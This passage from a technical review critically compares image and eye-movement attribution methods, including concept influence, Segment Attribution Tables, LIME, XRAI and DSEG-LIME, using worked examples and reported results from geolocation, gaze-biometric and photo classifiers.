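The low score for roads seems to conflict with *PIGEON* (2023), which shows heatmaps from another geolocation network for two Street View pictures. That network responded to road markings, utility posts, signs and vegetation, as professional players do. Two pictures are weak evidence, and Street View differs from people's holiday photographs, but both findings could be right. Suppose a road covers 30 per cent of a picture and contains 20 of the top 1,000 pixels, all on a painted line. The road's concept influence is 0.02 divided by 0.3, or 0.07. If the line covers 0.5 per cent of the picture and is its own segment, it scores 4. Theiner and colleagues report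 no score for painted lines, and the 5 per cent minimum would have excluded most of them anyway. It would also exclude most poles and bollards, the clues the GeoGuessr players named most often.

### Sky, skyline or edge

To test their idea that the high score for sky came from the skyline, Theiner and colleagues widened each segment by 3 pixels on every side, so that it included a strip beyond its own border, and calculated the scores again. These are the medians for the most accurate group:

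| Segment | Original | Gain | Widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 1.09 | 0.44 | 1.53 |
| Tower | 1.51 | 0.34 | 1.85 |
| Building | 1.13 | 0.17 | 1.30 |
| Sky | 1.29 | 0.16 | 1.45 |

Theiner and colleagues take the gains for mountains and towers as confirmation. Buildings gained hardly more than sky, and they attribute this to the variety of things the label covers. They expect skyscrapers alone to show the same effect as towers. But in their appendix, skyscrapers have a median of only 0.30 before widening. That median comes from a small number of photographs, but it is surprisingly low if skyscraper outlines help to identify a city.

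The test shows that many top-scoring pixels lie just outside the mountains and towers, but not which side of the border the network used, because widening both segments makes them overlap, and the pixels in the overlap count for both. Comparing the sizes of the gains doesn't identify the side either. Suppose the sky fills the top half of a picture, and a band of mountains below it fills an eighth. Of the top 1,000 pixels, 300 lie just above the skyline, 300 just below it, and the rest far off in the foreground. After widening, each segment contains 600. The sky's score rises from 0.6 to about 1.2, and the mountains' score from 2.4 to about 4.0. The mountains gain far more because they cover less of the picture, even though the pixels near the skyline are evenly divided between the two sides.

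Even an exact count for each side would not give a clear answer, because an outline is a contrast between two areas and disappears if either is painted to match the other. Scoring the skyline as its own segment would make more sense. However, a strip extending 3 pixels to either side of a straight skyline covers only 2.7 per cent of the picture, so the 5 per cent rule would exclude it.

Another possibility is that the heatmap favours edges of every kind. Theiner and colleagues report gains only for sky and three things that touch it, so we can't compare these with, say, the border between a road and a lawn. Other researchers have met the same problem in quite different pictures. *XRAI* (2019), which introduced a method for scoring regions, widens its segments by 5 pixels because scores on the two sides of a thin edge are often related. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency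 Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, widen theirs by 2 pixels because the highest scores in pictures of dogs, fire engines and zebras tend to lie at the edges of segments.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that some heatmaps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a black baseline may make edges stand out more cleanly. A skyline is often the sharpest edge in a landscape, so it might score highly even if the network makes little use of it. Repeating the measurement on an untrained network would have helped to rule this out.

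### Overlap and cause

Concept influence measures where high scores fall, but it doesn't measure what would happen if an object were missing. Theiner and colleagues say they did not set out to find the one object responsible for a guess, and they think it is wrong to reduce a decision to image regions alone.

The 1,000-pixel cut-off, borrowed from a method for comparing two heatmaps, discards 98 per cent of the scores and treats the rest as equal. A wide hillside with moderate scores everywhere may contribute a lot in total and still contain none of the top pixels. Taking the median over many photographs also hides variation between them. For waterfalls in the most accurate group, the median is 0.87 but the mean is 2.18, so a few photographs must have had very high scores.

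In *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) instead removed one kind of content at a time from the pictures, filled the gap from its surroundings, and counted how often the network's prediction changed. Their network distinguishes eight areas in and around Los Angeles. Removing vegetation changed 7.92 per cent of the predictions, sky 5.65 per cent, vehicles 1.91 per cent and text 1.83 per cent. As a control, they removed random areas of the same size. They caution against ranking the kinds of content by these figures, because the removed areas differed in size and accuracy from one kind to another. Painting over the sky also alters the skyline, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of sky and skyline either. Lee and colleagues did not remove roads or buildings, because filling such large areas could change the geometry of the scene.

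Segments chosen by their overlap with a heatmap can still contain real evidence. Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, trained a network to distinguish photographs of France, India and Japan. They selected high-scoring segments in 600 photographs and drew a rectangle around each. Hiding these rectangles reduced accuracy more than hiding random rectangles of similar size, and showing only these rectangles preserved more accuracy than showing only random ones.

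Durrieu and colleagues also tried a vocabulary suited to the task, about 200 clues taken from a GeoGuessr guidebook. The segmentation model that used these clues did better than an older version without them. But it also found many more segments, so the improvement may have come from covering more of the picture.

Theiner and colleagues offer their scores as a summary that is easier for users to understand, but they did not test the scores with users. Durrieu and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.

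### Segment Attribution Tables

Concept influence is an average in disguise. If the top 1,000 pixels each count as 1 and all the others as 0, a segment's concept influence is the average over its pixels multiplied by about 50, the number of pixels in the picture divided by 1,000. Hinns and Martens average the original scores instead:

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{p \in M_i} A_p$$

$M_i$ is the set of pixels in segment $i$, and $A_p$ is the score of pixel $p$. A Segment Attribution Table lists the average of $A_p$ over $M_i$ for every named segment in a picture, along with the segment's size and position.

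The method uses every score, but it has no reference point like 1. An average of 0.0135 can't be interpreted by itself, so Hinns and Martens mostly use ranks, with 1 for the highest-scoring segment in a picture. They drop the sign only after averaging, so positive and negative scores within a segment cancel out. If half the pixels in a segment score 5 and the other half −5, its average is 0 and it ranks near the bottom. Theiner and colleagues square the scores, so all of those pixels could be among their top 1,000.

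Both methods group results by name across a dataset, so a watermark counts as the same thing whichever corner it is in. Hinns and Martens also let the vocabulary change with the task, because their segmentation model segments whatever parts the user names. For each class, they asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic parts, such as a zebra's mane and stripes, and then edited the list.

Some parts are missing from some pictures, and how these gaps are counted can determine the result. In 100 photographs of chihuahuas, the segmentation model found eyes in 99 and claws in one. Claws ranked third or fifth in that photograph, depending on the heatmap method, but came last overall when each absence counted as a last place. Eyes came first with all six heatmap methods. Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can be misleading, because all six used the same segments and so had the same gaps.

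The method's best test used a planted clue. The researchers added a watermark to a random corner of some zebra training pictures, then trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras. They then put watermarks on all the test pictures and calculated the watermark's average rank among the twelve segments.

| Zebra training pictures with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.50 |
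| 10% | 9.74 |
| 15% | 4.98 |
| 20% | 3.88 |
| 25% | 2.27 |
| 50% | 1.92 |

The watermark rose sharply in the ranking once 15 per cent of the zebra pictures had one. Accuracy was a much weaker warning sign. Even at 25 per cent, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test pictures with and without watermarks. When every zebra picture had a watermark, the network relied only on the watermark and classified every animal in an unmarked picture as a horse.

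This is better evidence than the geolocation results, because the researchers knew what the network could have learned. A second test also went in the expected direction. The person ranked lower for a network trained on photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing in typical surroundings than for one whose training included other surroundings.

However, Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of twelve names themselves, in place of "neck". Someone who did not suspect a watermark would probably have left it off, and the table would have had no row for it. Hinns and Martens also did not test whether people find such faults sooner with a table than by looking through heatmaps, although they built the table mainly because reviewing heatmaps one by one is laborious.

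## Eye movements: counting the top-scoring moments in each kind of event

### Recognising a person by the way the eyes move

Krakowczyk and colleagues applied concept influence, which Theiner and colleagues had introduced for photographs, to a network that recognises people by their eye movements. An eye tracker records the direction of gaze 1,000 times a second, and software converts these positions into horizontal and vertical velocities in degrees per second.

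The eyes mostly alternate between fixations and saccades. In a fixation, they rest on one spot for around 250 milliseconds and take in what is there. In a saccade, they jump to the next spot, typically in 30 to 80 milliseconds and at up to 500 degrees per second. The eyes also make tiny movements during a fixation. They drift at less than half a degree per second, tremble, and sometimes make a small, quick jump called a microsaccade (Jäger, Makowski and colleagues, *Deep Eyedentification*, 2019).

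These movements differ enough between people to identify individuals. *Eye Know You Too* (Lohr and Komogortsev, 2022) proposes using them to unlock virtual-reality headsets, some of which already contain eye trackers. Older systems relied on features that a specialist can interpret directly, such as the average length of fixations, the average size of saccades and their peak velocity (*Assessing the Privacy Risk of Cross-Platform Identity Linkage using Eye Movement Biometrics*, 2024). Networks that work on the raw velocities are much more accurate. From one second of reading, Jäger and colleagues' network picked out the right one of 75 people 91.4 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent for an earlier method based on saccade features. But the network's input is thousands of velocities, none of which means much to a specialist.

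### A heatmap with four channels

In an earlier paper, *Selection of XAI Methods Matters*, Krakowczyk, Reich and colleagues (2022) drew heatmaps for the network that they later analysed by events. Their main example covers one second of a person following a jumping dot. It plots the horizontal and vertical velocity of each eye, and below each of these four traces are four red and blue strips, one per attribution method. The highest scores tend to coincide with spikes in velocity. On one spike, two of the methods gave the rise and the fall opposite signs, and the researchers found such contradictions hard to interpret.

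Five seconds of recording produce 10,000 scores, even for a single eye. A viewer can see that fast moments often score high, but can't tell whether the start, middle or end of a jump matters most, or whether the pattern holds for other people. The researchers concede that they could be accused of cherry-picking if they only inspect a few examples visually. They proposed using software that detects eye movements to count where the scores fall, and did so the following year.

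### From moments to events

The 2023 study used three public datasets:

| Dataset | People | What they looked at | Length of each recording | Top 2% of time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GazeBase | 100 | Dots, text and video | 5 seconds | 100 |
| JuDo1000 | 150 | Jumping dots | 1 second | 20 |
| Potsdam Textbook Corpus | 75 | Text | 1 second | 20 |

The network was Lohr and Komogortsev's EyeKnowYouToo, which is small by current standards, with about 123,000 adjustable weights. It identified the right person at least 90 per cent of the time on each dataset.

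Krakowczyk and colleagues found the events with standard software that works mainly on velocity. One program marked a fixation where the eye moved at no more than 20 degrees per second for at least 40 milliseconds and stayed within a small area. A second marked a saccade wherever the velocity rose well above the noise in the recording. The researchers kept saccades that lasted 9 to 100 milliseconds and peaked at 35 to 1,000 degrees per second, and they excluded anything that met neither definition.

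They then computed scores with Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which also works backwards through the network but passes on differences from a baseline. They kept the higher of the channel scores at each time step, selected the top 2 per cent of steps, and calculated each event type's concept influence.

Suppose a one-second recording has 1,000 steps, with 100 in saccades, 800 in fixations and 100 in neither. If 15 of the top 20 steps lie in saccades, the concept influence of saccades is

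$$\frac{15/20}{100/1000} = 7.5.$$

If one of the other five falls within a fixation, fixations score 0.05 divided by 0.8, or about 0.06. Saccades could score at most 10 in this recording, and fixations at most 1.25.

### Saccades, and the middle of saccades

Saccades scored far higher than fixations on all three datasets and with all three methods. Fixations rarely scored above 0.1. In the example recording, a score below 0.1 would mean that fixations contained at most one of the top 20 steps despite taking up 80 per cent of the time.

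The researchers also divided each saccade into phases, and added a short stretch on either side:

| Phase | Definition | Concept influence |
|---|---|---|
| Before | A third of the saccade's length, just before it starts | Close to zero |
| Rise | From the start until the eye reaches 80% of its peak velocity | About half that of the peak |
| Peak | At 80% of peak velocity or more | Highest |
| Fall | From the end of the peak phase to the end of the saccade | About half that of the peak |
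| After | A third of the saccade's length, just after it ends | Moderate |

The eye often wobbles briefly at the end of a saccade, a movement called a post-saccadic oscillation. Krakowczyk and colleagues suggest that these wobbles explain the moderate score after the saccade.

An eye-movement researcher can do more with these results than with a heatmap. Peak velocity was already a standard feature in older systems, so its high score connects the network to something researchers know how to measure. The difference between the phases before and after a saccade also points to a particular movement worth studying. For a 30-millisecond saccade, each of those phases lasts 10 milliseconds, so few people would notice the difference in heatmaps of five-second recordings. An earlier system described in *Eye Know You* (2021) had separate small networks for fixations, saccades and post-saccadic oscillations,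 so specialists already had reason to think the oscillations were useful. However, Krakowczyk and colleagues did not test whether researchers understood the network better with event scores than with heatmaps.

The results also depend on how the software separates one kind of eye movement from another, and Jäger and colleagues note that there is no general agreement on which velocity thresholds to use. The 2023 study counts microsaccades as saccades, although they occur during fixations, so anything the network learned from them adds to the score for saccades. A different rule could shift part of that score to fixations without any change in the network.

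### A baseline that looks like a fixation

The choice of baseline is a more serious reason to doubt the low scores for fixations. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline, two factors that *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) treats separately. The 2023 study used a baseline of zero, after rescaling the velocities so that zero stood for the average velocity. That average is close to no movement, because movements to the left and right nearly cancel out over a recording. A fixation is therefore close to the baseline almost by definition, while a saccade is far from it.

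Suppose the network is ten times as sensitive to a moment in a fixation as to one in a saccade. Rescaling divides both velocities by the same number, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| | Moment in a fixation | Moment in a saccade |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity (degrees per second) | 2 | 200 |
| Average gradient | 10 | 1 |
| Score | 20 | 200 |

The saccade still scores ten times as high. The two would score equally only if the network were a hundred times as sensitive to the fixation as to the saccade. The detection rules guarantee some gap in speed, since a fixation never exceeds 20 degrees per second and every saccade peaks at 35 or more. If the network were equally sensitive to every moment, the peak of even the slowest saccade would score higher than any moment of a fixation.

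So the method alone could produce low scores for fixations. This is an inference from the formula, and the 2023 study did not measure how much of the difference comes from the method. The researchers knew of the general problem, because Krakowczyk and colleagues had written in 2022 that a constant baseline biases scores downwards for inputs close to it. Ranking the moments by average gradient alone and counting again could check this.

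The three methods agree on saccades even though, in the 2022 study, the scores from layer-wise relevance propagation had almost no correlation with those from the other methods (coefficients between 0.003 and 0.018). They may agree because saccades matter most to the network, or because all three methods give little credit to inputs near zero. DeepLIFT also works with differences from the baseline, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that layer-wise relevance propagation can be read as implicitly using a zero baseline. The ranking of the phases doesn't show which explanation is right, because the eye is also fastest in the peak phase and slowest before the saccade starts.

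Zero velocity is a strange way to represent missing information about eye movements, because it describes a perfectly steady fixation. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) makes a similar point about rotation angles in physics, where 0 is a particular position. If the network recognised someone by unusually long fixations, the evidence would be a long run of velocities near zero, and those moments would get scores near zero, like the black camera's pixels. Gaps in the recording would also get scores near zero, because the researchers filled them with zeros.

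The scores are valid as a measure of what changed the network's output compared with a motionless eye. But Krakowczyk and colleagues go further and conclude that the velocity profiles of saccades contain more information about identity than those of fixations. Counting only the top 2 per cent of steps makes that conclusion harder to justify. If each of the 800 fixation steps in the earlier example scored 1 and each of the 100 saccade steps scored 5, fixations would contribute 800 points and saccades 500. All the top 20 steps would still lie in saccades, so fixations would have a concept influence of 0.

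The scores might seem to reflect more than velocity. Larger saccades are faster, a regularity that *GenEyePose* (Lin, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses to generate artificial eye movements. If scores simply followed velocity, the largest saccades should have had the most influence. But influence was highest for saccades lasting about 20 milliseconds, and on the two datasets with one-second recordings it peaked for saccades of less than 10 degrees.

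But part of this pattern may arise because short recordings have too few top steps for longer saccades to score as high as short ones. A one-second recording has only 20 top steps. If they all fall in one 20-millisecond saccade, its concept influence is 50, but if they all fall in one 60-millisecond saccade, it is only 16.7. In a five-second recording, which has 100 top steps, either saccade could reach 50. The peak for small saccades was much weaker on GazeBase, which has five-second recordings, as one would expect if this limit were responsible.

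### Tests that do not rely on the scores

The obvious test is to hide the fixations and see whether the network still recognises the person. Replacing them with zeros would change little, because their values are already close to zero, so fixations from another person would be a better replacement. In 2022, Krakowczyk and colleagues left out occlusion and Shapley values because they take too much computing time. They ran a perturbation test on short patches of the recording, and every method they tested did better than the random control. Since fixations take up most of a recording, most of the random patches probably fell on them. The result suggests that altering saccades harms recognition more than altering fixations, although it may depend on what replaced the patches.

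Better evidence comes from networks that receive only some of the movements. Jäger and colleagues built their network from two halves. The fast half sets velocities below 40 degrees per second to zero. The slow half receives slow movements almost unchanged but compresses fast ones, so a moderate saccade and a very fast one get similar values.

| Network | Accuracy after one second |
|---|---|
| Fast half alone | About 77% |
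| Slow half alone | About 88% |
| Both halves | 91.4% |

A network that could hardly distinguish the speeds of fast saccades thus did better than one that received only those speeds. This is strong evidence against the idea that slow movements reveal little about identity. The comparison doesn't isolate fixations, because the slow half still received the timing and direction of every saccade. The model performed worse when the researchers restricted the slow half to fixations and the fast half to saccades.

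The same study suggests another explanation for the low fixation scores. When Jäger and colleagues put all velocities on a single scale, the slow movements shrank to almost nothing, and a network trained on the result did no better than the fast half. EyeKnowYouToo also uses a single scale, so it may ignore most of what happens during a fixation. The low scores would then be accurate, but they would reflect how its designers prepared the data, and a network trained on differently prepared data might rely on fixations much more.

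However, EyeKnowYouToo must be able to use fixations to some extent. Lohr and Komogortsev tested it on people who stared at a point for five seconds. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system rejects the right person as often as it accepts a wrong one, was 9.38 per cent for staring and 3.66 per cent for reading. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Some of its accuracy on staring may come from microsaccades, which the 2023 study would count as saccades. Staring made up only a small part of the training data, so the network had less chance to learn from it.

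*Signal vs Noise in Eye-Tracking Data* (Raju, Friedman and colleagues, 2024) separated recordings by frequency instead of by event. Most of the information about identity was in the frequencies that researchers normally treat as eye movement, but some was in those they normally discard as noise. Both findings held for recordings made about 20 minutes apart and about a year apart.

Together, these studies make it likely that EyeKnowYouToo relies heavily on saccades, but they don't support the broader claim that fixations contain little information about a person's identity.

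### Later explanations of gaze networks

Lin and colleagues trained a network on artificial videos of eyes to detect saccades that overshoot or fall short of their target, then tested it on 113 patients. Their Grad-CAM maps became more intense whenever a saccade occurred. Grad-CAM doesn't compare the input with a motionless eye, so the objection about the baseline doesn't apply directly. But a network trained to judge saccades could be expected to respond to them. The researchers also relied on one printed example and a visual check of several other patients. Counting the scores in each event, as the 2023 study did, would have been more convincing.

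In *Deep Learning Characterizes Depression and Suicidal Ideation from Eye Movements*, Avramidis, Jeong and colleagues (2025) recorded 126 young adults as they read emotional sentences and pressed a button to agree or disagree. They aligned the recordings to the button press, so they could average Integrated Gradients scores across thousands of trials without detecting any events. Horizontal movements in the last 200 milliseconds before the response stood out in the averages. Vertical movements scored close to zero throughout, even though their weights inside the network were large.

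The researchers then trained new networks to check the difference between directions. They measured performance as the chance that a network ranks a random participant with depression or suicidal thoughts above a random healthy one. This chance was 0.793 with both directions and 0.781 with horizontal movements alone, while a network that received only vertical movements did worse than guessing. Retraining shows what information is available, not what the original network used, but here the results agree with the scores and don't depend on a baseline. They don't show which horizontal movements mattered, so a clinician would still not know whether to look for a faster saccade, an extra one or a shorter fixation in those last 200 milliseconds.

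## Photo classification: scoring regions instead of pixels

The studies of geolocation and eye movements scored single pixels or moments first and then grouped the scores. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method for photographs, which starts with the groups. It divides a photograph into superpixels and scores them by hiding them. They argued that people have to be able to understand an explanation, so it may need different inputs from the ones the model uses.

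### LIME: hiding random sets of regions

LIME only has to run the classifier on altered copies of the photograph, so it works with any classifier. It has five steps:

1. A segmentation program divides the photograph into superpixels, often 50 or more.
2. LIME makes about 1,000 copies of the photograph and hides a random set of superpixels in each. In the standard software, every superpixel has an even chance of disappearing from a copy.
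3. The classifier scores each copy for the class in question.
4. LIME gives each copy a weight, which is larger when fewer superpixels are missing.
5. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's scores from which superpixels are visible, and shows the reader the superpixels with the largest coefficients.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_{k} w_k z_k\Big)^2$$

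where $z_k$ is 1 if superpixel $k$ is visible in a copy and 0 if it is hidden, $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for that copy, and $\pi(z)$ is the copy's weight. The coefficient $w_k$ is the superpixel's score.

Suppose a photograph of a guitar has three superpixels: the neck, the body and the wall behind. The wall makes no difference to the classifier, which gives these scores for "guitar":

| Neck | Body | Score |
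|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Hidden | 0 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.3 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.5 |
| Visible | Visible | 0.9 |

If every combination occurs equally often and has the same weight, a superpixel's coefficient is the average score with it visible minus the average score with it hidden. The neck gets 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, the body gets 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, and the wall gets 0. The linear model also has a constant of −0.025, so it predicts 0.875 for the complete photograph, slightly below the actual score of 0.9. Showing the neck and body together raises the score by 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects, and a plain sum can't represent that extra increase.

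The error can be much larger on real images. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) tested LIME on a document classifier, using segments based on boxes and grids. LIME's linear model accounted for only 24 to 57 per cent of the variation in the classifier's scores, depending on the segments. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users how well the linear model fits.

The LIME paper's example was a photograph of a dog playing a guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. LIME showed ten superpixels for each class, and those for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which helps explain why the network confused the two instruments.

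Superpixels can also reveal evidence outside the object. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Before seeing LIME's regions, 12 of 27 people mentioned snow as a possible feature, and afterwards 25 did. But some evidence, such as the sepia tone that might lead a classifier to label a photograph "retro", doesn't belong to any particular superpixel.

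### What to put in the hole

To hide a superpixel, LIME must replace it with something. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) describes the default, which is to paint each hidden superpixel in its own average colour. Since the pixels in a superpixel are already similar, a patch of snow or clear sky may look almost the same after LIME has hidden it, and will then get a low score however much the classifier relies on it. *LIMEtree* (2020) repeated an explanation of a husky photograph with the same random combinations of hidden segments but with black as the fill colour, and the explanation changed.

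Black and grey patches also cause problems, because their shape can reveal what was removed. In an experiment from *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, a program searched for the order of removal that would keep a network's score high for longest. On one photograph of a bird, it removed the bird first, and the network still recognised the bird from the shape of the hole.

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight fill colours on a photograph that a network had classified as "band-aid", including black, the photograph's average colour and the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels. LIME didn't rank the band-aid first with any of them. It did when they filled the hidden regions by inpainting, in which a second network paints in plausible content. This is only one photograph, selected because ordinary LIME fails on it, but it shows that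 a better choice of colour isn't always enough.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) had already combined LIME with an older inpainting network. Lindl and colleagues used a network's internal features to measure how far 50,000 altered pictures were from real ones. The distance was 56.5 with the older inpainting network, 30.5 with LIME's flat patches of average colour and 6.7 with the newer inpainting network. By this measure, the older network's pictures were less realistic than LIME's.

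Inpainting can also restore the object it is supposed to remove. In a photograph of rose hips, the segmentation left traces of the fruit around the edge of the hole, and the inpainting network used them to paint the rose hips back in. Widening the hole by 8 pixels solved the problem. However, a wider hole also removes a strip of the neighbouring segments, so the score no longer measures the effect of removing one segment alone.

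Vision transformers process a picture as a set of square patches, so they can get around the problem by running with some patches left out. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that leaving patches out distorted a transformer's predictions less than painting them black. LIME's explanations also highlighted the foreground more often for a transformer than for a standard ResNet-50. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove the explanations are better, since a model may really be using the background.

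### XRAI: adding the densest region first

*XRAI* computes Integrated Gradients scores for single pixels and pools them into regions, without making holes in the image. It still needs baselines and uses two, one black and one white. A dark pixel is close to black and far from white, and the two distances add up to the same total for every pixel. Using both baselines therefore avoids the black camera problem described earlier.

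The method also avoids relying on a single segmentation. It runs a segmentation program six times, from fine to coarse, so that each pixel belongs to several overlapping regions. It then builds up the explanation one region at a time, always choosing the region with the highest

$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|}\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

Here $M$ is the area already chosen, $s \setminus M$ is the part of region $s$ outside that area, and $A_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. XRAI adds the region whose new pixels have the highest average score.

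Suppose a bird's head covers 100 pixels with a total score of 50, the whole bird covers 400 pixels with a total of 120, and a branch covers 200 pixels with a total of 20. The average scores per pixel are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the head comes first. The rest of the bird covers 300 pixels with a total score of 70, an average of 0.23, so it comes second. A reader who wants a small explanation can stop at the head.

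Pooling helps when Integrated Gradients divides credit arbitrarily. The researchers constructed two-pixel pictures in which both pixels mattered equally. The method sometimes gave one pixel a score of zero, but the two scores always added up to 1. Pooling also helps because scores can be negative. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog lowered the score for "cat" from 1.0 to 0.6, so its region gets a negative total and ranks low, even if some of its pixels have high scores.

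To test the rankings, the researchers blurred each photograph, sharpened the highest-ranked parts first and measured how quickly the network's score recovered. A higher figure means a faster recovery.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Inception |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.601 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.278 |

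In a test that used compressed file size to measure how much of the picture was sharp, XRAI did much better than the pixel scores it is made from, but only about as well as Grad-CAM. The researchers rejected area as a measure because it would penalise connected regions, which is reasonable but helps XRAI. XRAI had a clearer lead over Grad-CAM, 0.836 to 0.742, in matching the outlines of objects, but that doesn't measure how well it matches what the network used.

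### Different segments, different answers

LIME normally uses a single segmentation. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) were among the first to test how much its explanations depend on that segmentation, in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise malaria in photographs of blood cells, then took 85 infected cells that it had classified correctly. For each cell, they compared LIME's top superpixel with the area a person had marked as the sign of infection. They measured the match by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover.

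| Superpixel method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Quick-Shift, LIME's default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quick-Shift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

The default did worst, but it was the only one the researchers had not tuned to maximise the overlap. A low overlap also doesn't always mean that LIME picked the wrong place. If the parasite covers 100 pixels and lies inside a superpixel of 190, the overlap is 0.53 even though LIME has found it. Compact-Watershed makes small, even segments, which suit a small parasite. Schallner and colleagues expected it to do worse on large, uneven features and did not present their ranking as universal.

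Chowdhury and Dubey (2026), in *MOXIE*, tested whether the regions LIME highlights are enough for the classifier. They used four kinds of segment, with about 100 segments per picture, on 50 blood cells and 50 skin lesions. In one example of each, they blacked out everything except LIME's top five segments, and the network's confidence fell from at least 0.99 to almost zero. LIME doesn't guarantee that its top regions will be enough. A coefficient measures what a region adds on average when a random half of the others are visible, and five patches on a black background are unlike anything in the training data. Still, a doctor who saw only those patches could easily assume they were enough.

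Their own method searches for several alternative sets of segments that preserve the classifier's confidence while showing as little as possible. Felzenszwalb and Watershed segments seemed to give the most compact explanations when measured by number of segments, but in the examples they covered more of the picture than the other two kinds because each segment was larger. For blood cells, one of the alternatives matched or beat LIME's explanation on both size and confidence in only 27 to 39 per cent of cases.

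*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* shows that explanations can be stable without being faithful. A coarse grid of 4 by 4 squares gave the most stable rankings, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.93 for boxes fitted to the document, but the boxes did better on both tests of faithfulness. Adding a fine grid to the boxes lowered the correlation to 0.62.

### Segments that follow objects

Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, took their segments from Segment Anything, a large network that outlines objects and their parts without needing a list of object names. Their method, DSEG-LIME, leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. The outlines overlap (for example, a car door lies inside a car), so the software arranges them in a tree with whole objects above their parts. It discards outlines smaller than 500 pixels and assigns any leftover area to the nearest segment.

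The user chooses the level of detail. At the first level, LIME scores whole objects. At the second, the software splits the highest-scoring objects into parts and runs LIME again, so the user can see whether a car's windscreen or its doors contributed more to the classification.

Knab and colleagues selected 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and explained the predictions of the network EfficientNetB4. They adjusted four older segmentation methods to produce about as many segments as Segment Anything, which averaged 21 per photograph. Each explanation highlighted up to three segments. The first two columns of results are numbers of photographs out of 100.

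| Segments | Prediction changed after hiding the highlighted segments | Prediction survived with only those segments visible | Average rating by people, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 | 77 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 3.01 |
| Quick-Shift | 33 | 68 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 2.59 |

DSEG-LIME did much better than the other methods when the researchers hid the highlighted segments, but not when they showed only those segments. This is probably because superpixels can divide one object among several segments. If they split a dog into ten pieces and LIME highlights three, the other seven may still be enough to recognise the dog after those three are hidden. Segment Anything puts the whole dog in one segment, so hiding that segment hides the whole dog. DSEG-LIME's explanations were also slightly larger, with an average size of 0.17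 compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the others. In a test that removed segments one at a time, DSEG-LIME did worse than SLIC and Watershed with the standard version of LIME, but better than both with three newer versions.

The ratings come from 87 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They saw 20 of the photographs with all five explanations and rated each explanation from least to most effective. DSEG-LIME got the top rating in 1,042 of 1,740 cases. This is good evidence that people like explanations that follow objects, but not that they understood the network better, because nobody had to predict its behaviour or find a mistake. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can seem intuitive without reflecting how the model works.

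*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets users draw the segments themselves. Twenty people tried it on five photographs and rated it above ordinary LIME on every question. The researchers warn that people won't outline something they don't expect to matter, such as a lesion they haven't noticed. Hinns and Martens's table has the same weakness. It could rank the watermark only because they had put it on the list.

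LIMEcraft also lets the user change a segment's colour, shape or position instead of hiding it, which helps show which properties of a region matter. In one example, a skin classifier gave an image of a mole a 55 per cent probability of being a "melanocytic nevus", the medical term for a mole. When Hryniewska and colleagues changed the mole's colour, the prediction changed to a benign keratosis, at 99.8 per cent. Enlarging the mole changed the prediction to melanoma, at 53 per cent.

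### When the outline covers more than the evidence

Suppose a classifier recognises a dog entirely by its face. The face covers 10 per cent of the photograph and the whole dog 40 per cent. An explanation that highlights the whole dog passes both of Knab and colleagues' main tests, because hiding the dog changes the prediction and showing only the dog preserves it. Yet three quarters of the highlighted area contributed nothing to the prediction. Going down a level in the tree could reveal this if Segment Anything outlines the face as a separate part.

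In the 2025 workshop paper *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad measured how far heatmaps for a ResNet-50 differ from object outlines. On everyday photographs, Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60 per cent of the object on average. LIME and an approximation of Shapley values often placed 30 per cent or more of the highlighted area outside the object. The outlines came from a newer version of Segment Anything, which used the heatmaps as hints about where to look, so the outlines and heatmaps were not fully independent.

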